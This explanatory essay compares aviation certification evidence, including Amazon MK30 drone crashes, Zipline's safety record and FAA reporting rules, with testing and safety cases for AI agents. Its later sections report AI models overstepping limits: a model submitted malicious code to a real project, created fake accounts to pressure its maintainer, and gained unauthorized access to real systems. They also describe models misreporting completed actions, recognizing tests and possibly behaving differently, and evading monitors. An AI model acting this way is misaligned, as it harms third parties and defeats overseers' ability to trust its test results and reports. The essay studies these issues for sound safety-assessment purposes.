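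Wisk will also take part in a Texas project under a federal pilot program that allows aircraft to fly real missions before certification. Participating aircraft must already be going through the certification process (Oreskovic, 2026, *Electric air taxis are finally ready for takeoff*). In December, the air taxi company Archer completed its purchase of Wisk from Boeing, which received a stake of nearly 20% in Archer and kept access to Wisk's technology for its own aircraft (Browning, 2026, *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid*).

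The FAA has not yet decided what landing sites for aircraft with no pilot on board will need. It published draft design standards for vertical-flight sites in October and expects to finish them in the summer of 2027, but it postponed guidance for these aircraft until after further research. Until then, airports that expect them will have to work out arrangements with the FAA's district offices.

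## Accidents and service records after approval

Once an aircraft is in service, it flies far longer than it did in testing and meets conditions that nobody thought to test. Service can also prove an assumption wrong. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, showed that Boeing was wrong about how pilots would respond. To use this experience, regulators have to hear about failures, find out what caused them and get the whole fleet fixed without introducing new faults.

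### From one accident to the whole fleet

In the US, the holder of a type certificate must tell the FAA about certain failures and defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and some serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the FAA's approvals. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on an Amazon drone crash, the agency looks for causes and does not assign blame. US law keeps its findings on causes out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

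The NTSB can only make recommendations. After a Learjet ran off a runway in Arizona in February 2025, the NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations and a report on making sure that Learjets' main landing gear is securely attached. *Runway Excursion and Subsequent Collision with Parked Airplane* (NTSB, 2025) describes the recommendations. The FAA can turn such advice into an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of the same design, so one accident can lead to repairs on hundreds of aircraft that have never had a problem.

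A manufacturer also needs the FAA's approval before it makes a major change to a certified design, meaning one that could appreciably affect the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or handling. Minor changes get a lighter review. The line between major and minor changes is harder to draw for software, because altering one number can change how the whole aircraft behaves.

Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, flies under an exemption instead of a type certificate. The FAA controls it through the exemption's conditions and through operations specifications, which list what an operator may fly and where. In *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), the agency revisited an environmental review it had written for the older MK27-2 before amending the specifications for the MK30 at Amazon's test range in Oregon.

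### The MK30 software update of December 2024

Amazon began delivering to customers in Texas and Arizona with the MK30 in November 2024. On December 16, two MK30s crashed four minutes apart at the Oregon range. Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the first had dropped its package at a dummy house and was returning to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 meters). The second did the same at 183 feet.

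In both cases, the software had registered a landing while the drone was still in the air. The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", in a statement reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The altitude reading came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. If rain was the trigger, the update could have passed any number of test flights in dry weather. Otherwise, the update was faulty in ordinary conditions, and a few test flights were enough to reveal the fault.

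The older MK27 had two backup sensors called squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers left the prongs off the MK30, which drops packages from about 13 feet and doesn't land in customers' yards. Three people familiar with the program told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes.

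Amazon called this reporting misleading. It said that it had found other ways to do the switches' job and that it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented an accident. The NTSB's probable cause doesn't mention the switches, so the claim that they would have helped rests on anonymous sources. Still, if the voting worked as those sources described, it would have stopped this fault. Neither prong is pushed in at 217 feet, so the two switches would have outvoted the lidar.

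Amazon was testing the update at its test range, so the drones crashed away from customers' homes. This is a good argument for testing every change before release. The crashes also show why flights with old software are weak evidence that an update is safe. A reviewer who knew the MK27 might have considered a more sensitive lidar harmless because two other sensors could override it, but the MK30 no longer had those sensors.

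Amazon continued deliveries for another month, then paused them on January 17, 2025. It told GeekWire that the crashes were not the primary reason. The company had found that dust around Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, lead to wrong altitude readings, a weakness that was missed during approval and discovered through service in the desert. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing on March 12, and Amazon resumed deliveries that spring. It said the drone now used several sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident.

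During the pause, another MK30 crashed in a test of its automatic landing fallback. Testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone overhead. The MK30 detected the second drone, descended to avoid it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the crash to the MK30's failure to stay clear of the cart, which doesn't explain why it took off again. Investigators did not travel to the site, and their analysis relies on what Amazon reported. For small drone crashes, the NTSB may therefore be drawing its independent conclusions from facts supplied by the operator.

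### Two drones and one crane

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's narratives of the collisions.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstructions |
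| 7:30–8:00 | The crane goes up |
| 9:47 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49 | It hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane |

The weather was clear and calm. The drones were due to fly at about 200 feet, and the crane's operator estimated its tip at 197 feet. Both batteries caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, though Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

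Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The scans were about five hours apart, so an obstacle that went up at a random time between them would stand for two and a half hours on average before anyone looked for it. The approval in effect assumed a clear route, and that assumption was out of date an hour after the morning scan.

According to Particle.news, Amazon's internal review found no fault in the drones, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If nothing malfunctioned, the design relied on people on the ground to know about every tall object along the route. Flights over clear routes would not have revealed that weakness, however many were completed without failure.

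The second collision was easier to prevent, because that drone took off seven minutes after the first one's flight data ended and headed the same way. A rule that grounds other flights on a route when a drone is lost there would have kept it on the ground. In its comments on Part 108, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the two crashes as evidence of a systemic problem, and the timeline supports it on this point.

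Amazon paused its Arizona flights the next day and said they would resume the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The federal investigations had just begun. An operator can fix a scanning schedule faster than investigators can finish a report, but in those first days the public had only Amazon's assurance that the fix was enough.

The official label is also misleading, because a count of accidents alone would leave out both crane collisions. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the agency's records, lists the first collision as an "incident" even though the drone suffered substantial damage. Under NTSB rules, substantial damage to a drone makes an event an accident only if the drone holds an airworthiness certificate or approval. The drone that hit the cart had an experimental certificate, while the Arizona drones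 flew under an exemption, which probably explains why only the test crash counts as an accident.

### A cable strike and its repeat

On November 18, 2025, an MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas. The drone made an automatic emergency landing, and Amazon reported the event. The FAA investigated. The NTSB did not, and told FLYING that this was a "non-action event."

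A year later, on November 20, 2026, an MK30 made a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). While climbing away, it hit a fiber-optic cable and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbor's roof and got tangled in power lines, so the utility had to cut the power to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Nobody was hurt. This time the FAA and the NTSB are both investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

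The two flights began with nearly the same mistake but ended very differently. This is the main reason to study minor events closely, because they show what is likely to go wrong again and usually far outnumber serious ones.

Nobody outside Amazon can say how often its MK30 drones hit something. At least four have done so on commercial flights, but FLYING found in November 2025 that Amazon had given no delivery total since it passed 100 deliveries in 2023. Four collisions would be a rate of one in 2,500 if Amazon had made 10,000 deliveries, or one in 250,000 if it had made a million.

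### Zipline's clean record

The largest record comes from Zipline, an American company that began commercial drone deliveries in 2016. In July, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.5 million deliveries and 135 million miles "without a safety incident". If this means nobody was seriously injured, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that serious injuries occur less than about once in 830,000 deliveries.

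At an assumed average speed of 60 miles per hour, 135 million miles take 2.25 million flight hours. With no deaths in that time, the upper bound on the death rate is one per 750,000 hours. That is a strong record by the standards of drone testing, but slightly too short to show that the rate meets the European target of less than one death on the ground per million hours, which would take 3 million hours without a death.

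All these figures come from Zipline, and the safety claim varies between documents. Zipline's *Safety Facts* reports 130 million miles without "a serious injury". In slides presented to ICAO, the company claims no injuries or deaths. Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast page from a Zipline investor, gives 140 million miles and "zero incidents". A drone crash in an empty field would be consistent with the first two claims but hardly with the last.

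Zipline's aircraft release a parachute when they can't resolve a problem in flight, and the company sends someone to collect them. Zipline doesn't say how often this happens. In the FAA's durability and reliability testing, a parachute landing outside the recovery area counts as a failure. According to Sequoia's page, a backup flight computer recently saved a delivery in mid-flight. A regulator would want to count the first computer's failure even though the backup worked, but the claim of "zero incidents" leaves it out.

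Zipline also compares its safety record with that of cars. It calculates that driving 130 million miles on US roads leads to more than 600 crashes, nearly 100 injuries and at least one death. Many of those injuries are to people inside the cars, and a delivery drone has nobody inside. A fairer comparison would be between people hurt on the ground by drones and people hurt by vans making the same deliveries. Zipline gives the number of crashes for cars but not for its drones.

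### Old flights and new ones

Zipline's totals cover ten years, during which its aircraft and software changed. If the current software had made only the last 100,000 deliveries, those alone would support a bound of one serious injury in 33,000 deliveries, 25 times weaker than the bound from the full record. As with test hours, Zipline would have to justify counting the older flights.

Companies can also use a change of version to discard bad results. OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022) describes ten crashes of Amazon drones at the Oregon range, which reporters found through a public records request. A drone crashed almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022. Amazon replied that these crashes involved a model it had since retired. That is reasonable as long as a company that excludes an old model's crashes also excludes its successful flights.

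Zipline's flights have also become shorter. Its deliveries have averaged 54 miles of flying each, but its new restaurant orders can arrive in as little as five minutes, so they cover only a few miles. Many of the older flights carried medical supplies to distant hospitals. A short suburban delivery involves less cruising per package, but more time near houses, people and cables. The number of deliveries is therefore a better measure of the new exposure than miles flown, although it doesn't show how many past deliveries were in suburbs.

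Finally, the number of flights is about to grow greatly. Walsh (2026) reported in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* that Zipline wants permission for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson. At that rate, it would match its ten-year total in 19 days. If the true rate of serious injuries were at the upper bound, there would be about 57 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out the upper bound. Chen (2026) reported in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership* that Zipline and Uber are aiming for a million drone deliveries a day.

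### What operators would report under Part 108

Part 108, if the final rule keeps the terms the FAA proposed, would fill some of these gaps. The FAA fact sheet lists what operators would have to report:

- how many hours each drone has flown, along with its registration, make and model
- landings that were unplanned or made as a precaution
- cases in which the operator lost control of a drone or contact with it, and malfunctions that took one outside its permitted area
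- failures of the automated services that keep drones apart
- security breaches that cost the operator control of a drone, and intrusions into its buildings, computer networks or data
- any operation that does more than $500 of damage to property

Flight hours, which Amazon doesn't publish, would let the FAA calculate accident rates. Zipline's parachute landings and the emergency landing in Waco would count as unplanned landings, so the agency would learn about events that hurt nobody. Operators would also have to keep a record of every flight, including its path, duration and assigned staff, which investigators could use after an accident.

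If a backup computer took over and completed the delivery, the incident would probably not appear in these reports. The operator would have to record the mechanical issue, but the fact sheet doesn't list such issues among those operators must report. The fact sheet also doesn't mention publishing the reports, so people who live under a delivery route might still depend on company press releases.

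The reports would identify a drone's model but, going by the fact sheet, not its software version. Manufacturers would keep records of each configuration, so the FAA could match reports to software versions if it asked for those records. It would need to do so because it plans to use data to concentrate its staff on complex and higher-risk operations (*Drone Normalization Strategy Report*, 2026). If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 received an update that made them fail ten times as often, the failure rate for the whole fleet would rise by only 45%, which could easily be mistaken for normal monthly variation.

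## Whether aviation's analysis and test evidence can be produced for AI agents

The evidence that regulators accept for unmanned aircraft depends on four conditions. Engineers must know the limits of what the system is meant to do and be able to list the ways it could fail. They must also test the version that goes into service, under conditions that resemble real use. Aircraft meet these conditions imperfectly, as the crane collisions involving Amazon's drones showed, but well enough for the evidence to be useful.

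Most AI agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Other software gives the model instructions and information, and carries out the actions the model writes down, such as looking up a record or sending a payment. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy, and pays or refuses without anyone checking. A serious error would be paying hundreds of dollars to someone who is not owed the money.

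### A bounded function

An autopilot that holds altitude can only move the aircraft's controls. The refund agent's job is about as narrow, but the model underneath can also write computer code or draft a contract. In practice, the agent can act only through the tools its surrounding software provides, so one that can only look up orders and send payments can do limited damage. If a developer also lets it run code or browse the web to deal with unusual cases, nobody can list everything it might do.

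An AI agent given a bounded task can still act outside it, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

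The testers had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's general-release models, so the result of nine in 43 doesn't show how a deployed agent would behave. But the exercise's clear goal didn't confine the model. An approval for a refund agent would therefore have to specify the agent's tools and permissions, such as a spending cap, as well as its task.

### Listing what could go wrong

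Engineers can do a functional hazard assessment for the refund agent. It could pay the wrong amount, pay the wrong person, refuse a valid claim or reveal another customer's order. It could also tell a customer that it has sent a refund when it hasn't. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) counts such false claims as a separate type of defect, and they accounted for 99 of the 4,179 defects in 10,000 test exchanges from finance and healthcare. Engineers can grade each outcome by severity much as they would for an aircraft.

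Finding causes is harder, because a fault tree needs components that fail in known ways at roughly known rates, and nobody can divide a language model into such components. Its failures also tend to look like success. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of incidents in an agent system running continuously in real use. The dominant failures were "fail-plausible", meaning that the agent produced a believable account where ordinary software would have shown an error. The failures that went unnoticed longest arose between components, for example between the code in the developers' repository and the version that was running.

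Researchers can measure this weakness by breaking an agent's tools on purpose, much as the FAA requires drone makers to disable a motor or cut the command link. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), seven models with public weights had to report counts using tools that sometimes failed without an error message. They gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault. Adding a reviewer that relied on a model's reading of the result lowered that only to 73.8%.

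Warnings alone did little, as the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs in which a check flagged it as suspect. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Software that accepted only counts that had passed a separate check brought the rate down to between 0.5% and 24.8%, depending on the model. The last result is encouraging for designers of run-time monitors, but it required a check that didn't depend on the model's judgment.

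The failed reviewer is an example of common-cause failure. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions, and a second model reviewing its decisions misses one error in 100. If they fail independently, one bad payment gets through in every 100,000 decisions. If both are copies of the same model and the reviewer accepts half of the agent's errors, one gets through in every 2,000 decisions, fifty times as many.

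*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also warns that using one model in several layers can make them all fail together, but it treats the assumption of independence as overly cautious. That is correct for a system that fails whenever any one layer fails. But when one layer is a reviewer meant to catch the agent's mistakes, assuming the two fail independently makes the system look safer than it is.

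### A fixed configuration

Durability and reliability testing requires the drone's hardware and software to stay the same throughout. Language models change much faster than aircraft. The evaluation group METR published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5 on June 9 (METR, 2026). By November 11, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discussed the documentation for Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had introduced Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. That is a new model about every five or six weeks, less time than the FAA sometimes needed to review a single drone manual.

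The shop can keep using the model version it tested until the provider withdraws it. But the model is only part of the configuration. Someone at the shop may rewrite the agent's instructions, change the refund policy or rename a field in the order database, and any of these edits could change the agent's decisions.

The shop can't easily keep its old test results by arguing that a change is harmless, as a drone maker might, because nobody can reliably trace the effects of a change through a language model's weights. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* similarly concludes that when the model is replaced, the structure of the safety argument can stay, but engineers have to estimate the failure probabilities again from new runs. The shop would have to repeat its tests after every change that matters, which would be ruinous for a drone company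 but may take the shop less than a day.

### What 10,000 clean decisions show

Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 test decisions without a serious error. By the 3/n rule for flight tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the agent would make 300 serious errors in a million decisions. If each cost the shop $400, it would lose $120,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000.

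The bound assumes 10,000 independent trials. Test writers often start with a smaller number of situations and vary the wording. Suppose they wrote 500 situations, each in 20 versions. If the agent misunderstands the policy on gift cards, it may fail in every version of the gift-card case, so the other 19 versions add little. A correction from survey statistics gives a rough effective number of trials, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between errors in versions of the same situation:

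n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between versions | Effective number of trials | Serious errors per million that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 3,448 | 870 |
| 0.5 | 952 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 500 | 6,000 |

Agents' results do cluster in this way. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an inexpensive model handling simulated airline requests succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts. If every attempt had independently had that same chance of success, the model would have succeeded on all five attempts for about 0.2% of tasks, but it did so for 8.0%. Some tasks were much easier for it than others, so repeating a task added less information than trying a new one. The runs that broke the airline's policy produced no error message, so an operator would not have known which ones to repeat.

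Errors can also cluster after launch, because every copy of the agent uses the same model and instructions. If the shop introduces a holiday returns policy and the agent misreads it, it could send hundreds of wrong payments in one morning, just as every drone in a fleet could mishandle February 29.

Someone also has to recognize the errors, and a wrong refund is harder to notice than a crash because it looks like any other refund. If the grading method misses one serious error in five, the upper bound supported by a clean result rises from 300 to 375 serious errors per million decisions. If the grader is another copy of the same model, it may miss every error that comes from a misreading both copies share, and testing more decisions will not reveal that misreading.

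Deliberate attacks weaken the result further. Suppose one customer message in a million contains wording that tricks the agent into paying. A test of 10,000 typical messages would have a 99% chance of including none. But a fraudster can try thousands of variations, keep the one that works and post it on a forum. If 5,000 people then copy it, the agent may fail on all their requests. The 3/n rule describes how often an agent fails on messages drawn the same way as those in the test, and attackers deliberately choose messages that differ from those. Drones also face deliberate attacks, such as jamming and false satellite signals, but most hazards in a flight test, such as wind and worn bearings, aren't chosen by someone trying to make the aircraft fail.

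Paying specialists to attack the agent before launch is more useful here than adding ordinary test cases. But if they fail, that shows only that those people didn't find a successful attack in the time they had, and it doesn't provide an error rate.

### Models that recognize tests

Tests represent real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A language model may behave differently even when the test cases are realistic, because it may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI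 says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it by examining their internal activity in recorded audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The paper's main objection is that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the change in behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

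The effect on the refund agent's evidence could be large. If the agent recognized 96% of the 10,000 test cases as tests and took special care with them, only the other 400 would represent its behavior with real customers. Even if it made no serious errors in those 400, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 7,500 per million. This calculation is only an illustration, because AISI's figure comes from alignment evaluations, and an agent that misreads a date will probably misread it whether or not it suspects a test. Recognition matters most where the agent has a choice, such as whether to ignore a rule that keeps it from finishing the job.

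A model that believes it is being tested might also be less careful, because it has less reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are imaginary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

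Drone test pilots also know they are being tested, but the drone can't detect it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and investigators could eventually find the code responsible. Nobody wrote a rule of this kind into a language model, so investigators would have no such code to find if the model behaved differently during tests.

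So even when results improve, evaluators can disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed over whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. Either cause would produce the same test results, but only better training gives reason to expect good behavior in service.

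Testers can make the simulated data and tool responses more realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. They can also run the same cases with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the decisions. The shop could do better by having the agent decide every live request for a trial period, while acting only on an employee's decisions. The requests are real, so they contain no signs of a test, and a wrong decision by the agent does no harm.

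### What reliability studies have measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent study, uses a framework drawn from aviation and other safety-critical industries. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline, some of which involved refunds. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

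They scored consistency separately from success. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three successes in five score 0.04. This is a sensible way to treat automation, because a company can avoid giving an agent tasks it always fails but can't plan around unpredictable failures.

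Reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, with a moderate rise on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Consistency was low for every model, and small models often matched or beat large ones. Most models performed well when tools timed out or returned errors, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

The good results with broken tools seem to conflict with the 74% of wrong counts described earlier. The two experiments used different models, but the type of fault probably explains much of the difference. An agent can detect a timeout and try again, but a silent fault gives it no sign that anything has gone wrong. An applicant could therefore pass a fault-injection test with an agent that handles every reported failure but accepts bad output whenever a tool fails silently.

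The newest models, however, were better at estimating their own chance of success and broke far fewer of the airline's rules. Serious violations were rare, but the most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is the refund agent's main hazard. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because a good average can hide rare but disastrous failures.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their developers have since released better ones, so current agents may be more consistent. The study also did not test deliberate attacks, and it relied on a language model to judge violations. Its airline tasks came from a set of 50, but the researchers discarded 24 of those because of faults such as wrong answer keys.

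Twenty-six tasks can be enough to rank models but not to certify one, because even an agent that succeeded on all of them could have an error rate of about 11%. Repeating each task five times would help only a little. Comparing ways to recover from a failure also takes many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested how agents recover by running each possible recovery action many times. When the best action succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the next, 128 runs per action identified it with statistical confidence 97.9% of the time. When the gap was 6 points, even 512 runs per action almost never did. Gaps are typically 5 to 10 points, so a designer choosing a fallback this way would need hundreds or thousands of runs per action.

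### Where agents are easier to test than aircraft

Runs on that scale are affordable for software. If one test decision takes two minutes and costs five cents, 100 copies of the agent working in parallel can make 10,000 decisions in less than three and a half hours for $500. With 1,000 copies, three million decisions take about four days and cost $150,000. If those three million decisions were independent, representative and free of serious errors, they would support an upper bound of one serious error per million decisions. The agent can work through the cases without waiting for customers to write, but this shortcut hardly helps with flight-control software.

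Realistic test cases run out first. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day needs more than eight years to collect three million, and its products and policies will have changed by then. A person or a model can write artificial requests, but these contain only the situations that the person thought of or the model produced.

Recorded cases also let the shop run last month's requests through a new model before switching, and examine every decision that differs from the old one's. The shop can restart the agent just before a mistake and try a different instruction, whereas an aircraft can't return to the moment before its motor failed. Recorded cases are less useful when the new agent asks a question that the old one didn't, because the customer's answer isn't in the record. The shop then needs a simulated customer, which brings back the problems of realism and recognition.

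Agents can also leave a full record of their actions, so a company can search old runs for a newly discovered type of failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in a group of transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

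No airline could review its whole history this way. But the search could miss anything its filters didn't catch, and the reviewer was a model from the same family. To estimate how much the scans missed, an independent reviewer using a different model could check a random sample of the transcripts they cleared.

### Safety cases and METR's critique

Tests alone wouldn't justify approval even if they were much better, so developers have begun to combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and describes four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted even though it is able to cause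 one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it no longer applies once the system becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic tried something close to a safety case the following year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Anthropic's newer risk reports cover several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

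The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, and parts of it resemble an aircraft safety assessment. One is that the threat modeling is sufficient, which corresponds to having a complete list of failure conditions. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic would probably prevent most of the resulting harm. But the claims express likelihood in terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", where the FAA would set a number.

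Finding no bad behavior is reassuring if a model can't hide it, so much depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to monitor them. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests would expose such a model nine times out of ten. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the tests would expose the model only two times out of ten, because it recognizes that it is being tested, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

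Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

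A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting most of the argument for it. Aviation regulators do something similar when they approve a drone because it is light and flies over fields, without being convinced that it is reliable. METR accepted what Clymer and colleagues call an argument from inability, so its agreement holds only while the models lack the relevant abilities. The limits of what models can do are also getting harder to establish. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged from this and other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

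METR has also examined Anthropic's separate argument about AI that automates research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

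These reviews come closer to independent certification than anything most AI companies offer, but they lack some of its protections. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a power that aircraft makers don't have over the NTSB, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive access to internal data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

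The reviews also arrive late. The August report described the situation on July 15, and the misalignment review came out 14 weeks later, when Anthropic already had newer models. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz lists an alignment risk update presented as a "delta", or change from the earlier assessment. Aircraft makers assess modifications similarly, but they can usually say which sections of the old analysis a new component affects.

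In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardized claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's numbered claims partly meet the first objection, since METR could say which parts of the argument it accepted. But no regulator wrote the list of claims or decided how much evidence each one needs, whereas in aviation the applicant and the regulator agree on both before testing begins.

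The developer's risk report is about catastrophes, so even an excellent one would not show how often the shop's agent pays the wrong person. The shop would need its own safety case, covering its policy, its tools and its customers. That case could rest mainly on the agent's inability to cause harm, and the shop would have stronger support for this argument than Anthropic does, because the payment software can block any refund larger than the original purchase, whatever the model outputs.

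## Operating limits and fallbacks for AI agents

A drone operator can cut the risk to people on the ground a thousandfold by flying over farmland instead of a city center. Similarly, a shop can limit the damage its refund agent does without making the agent more accurate. Limits on altitude and weight don't apply to an agent, so the shop has to limit other things.

### Limits on tools, data and money

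| Limit | Closest aviation counterpart | For the refund agent | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Approved types of flight | Look up orders and send refunds | Two tools that are safe separately can do harm together |
| Data | Area of flight | Only the orders of the customer who is writing | Nobody can reliably recall a copy |
| Counterparties | People under the route | Only the card that paid for the order | Distance protects nobody |
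| Value per action | Weight and speed | $200 per refund | An agent can split a large payment into small ones |
| Total value | Flights per day | $150,000 a day | Each copy of the agent may keep its own count |
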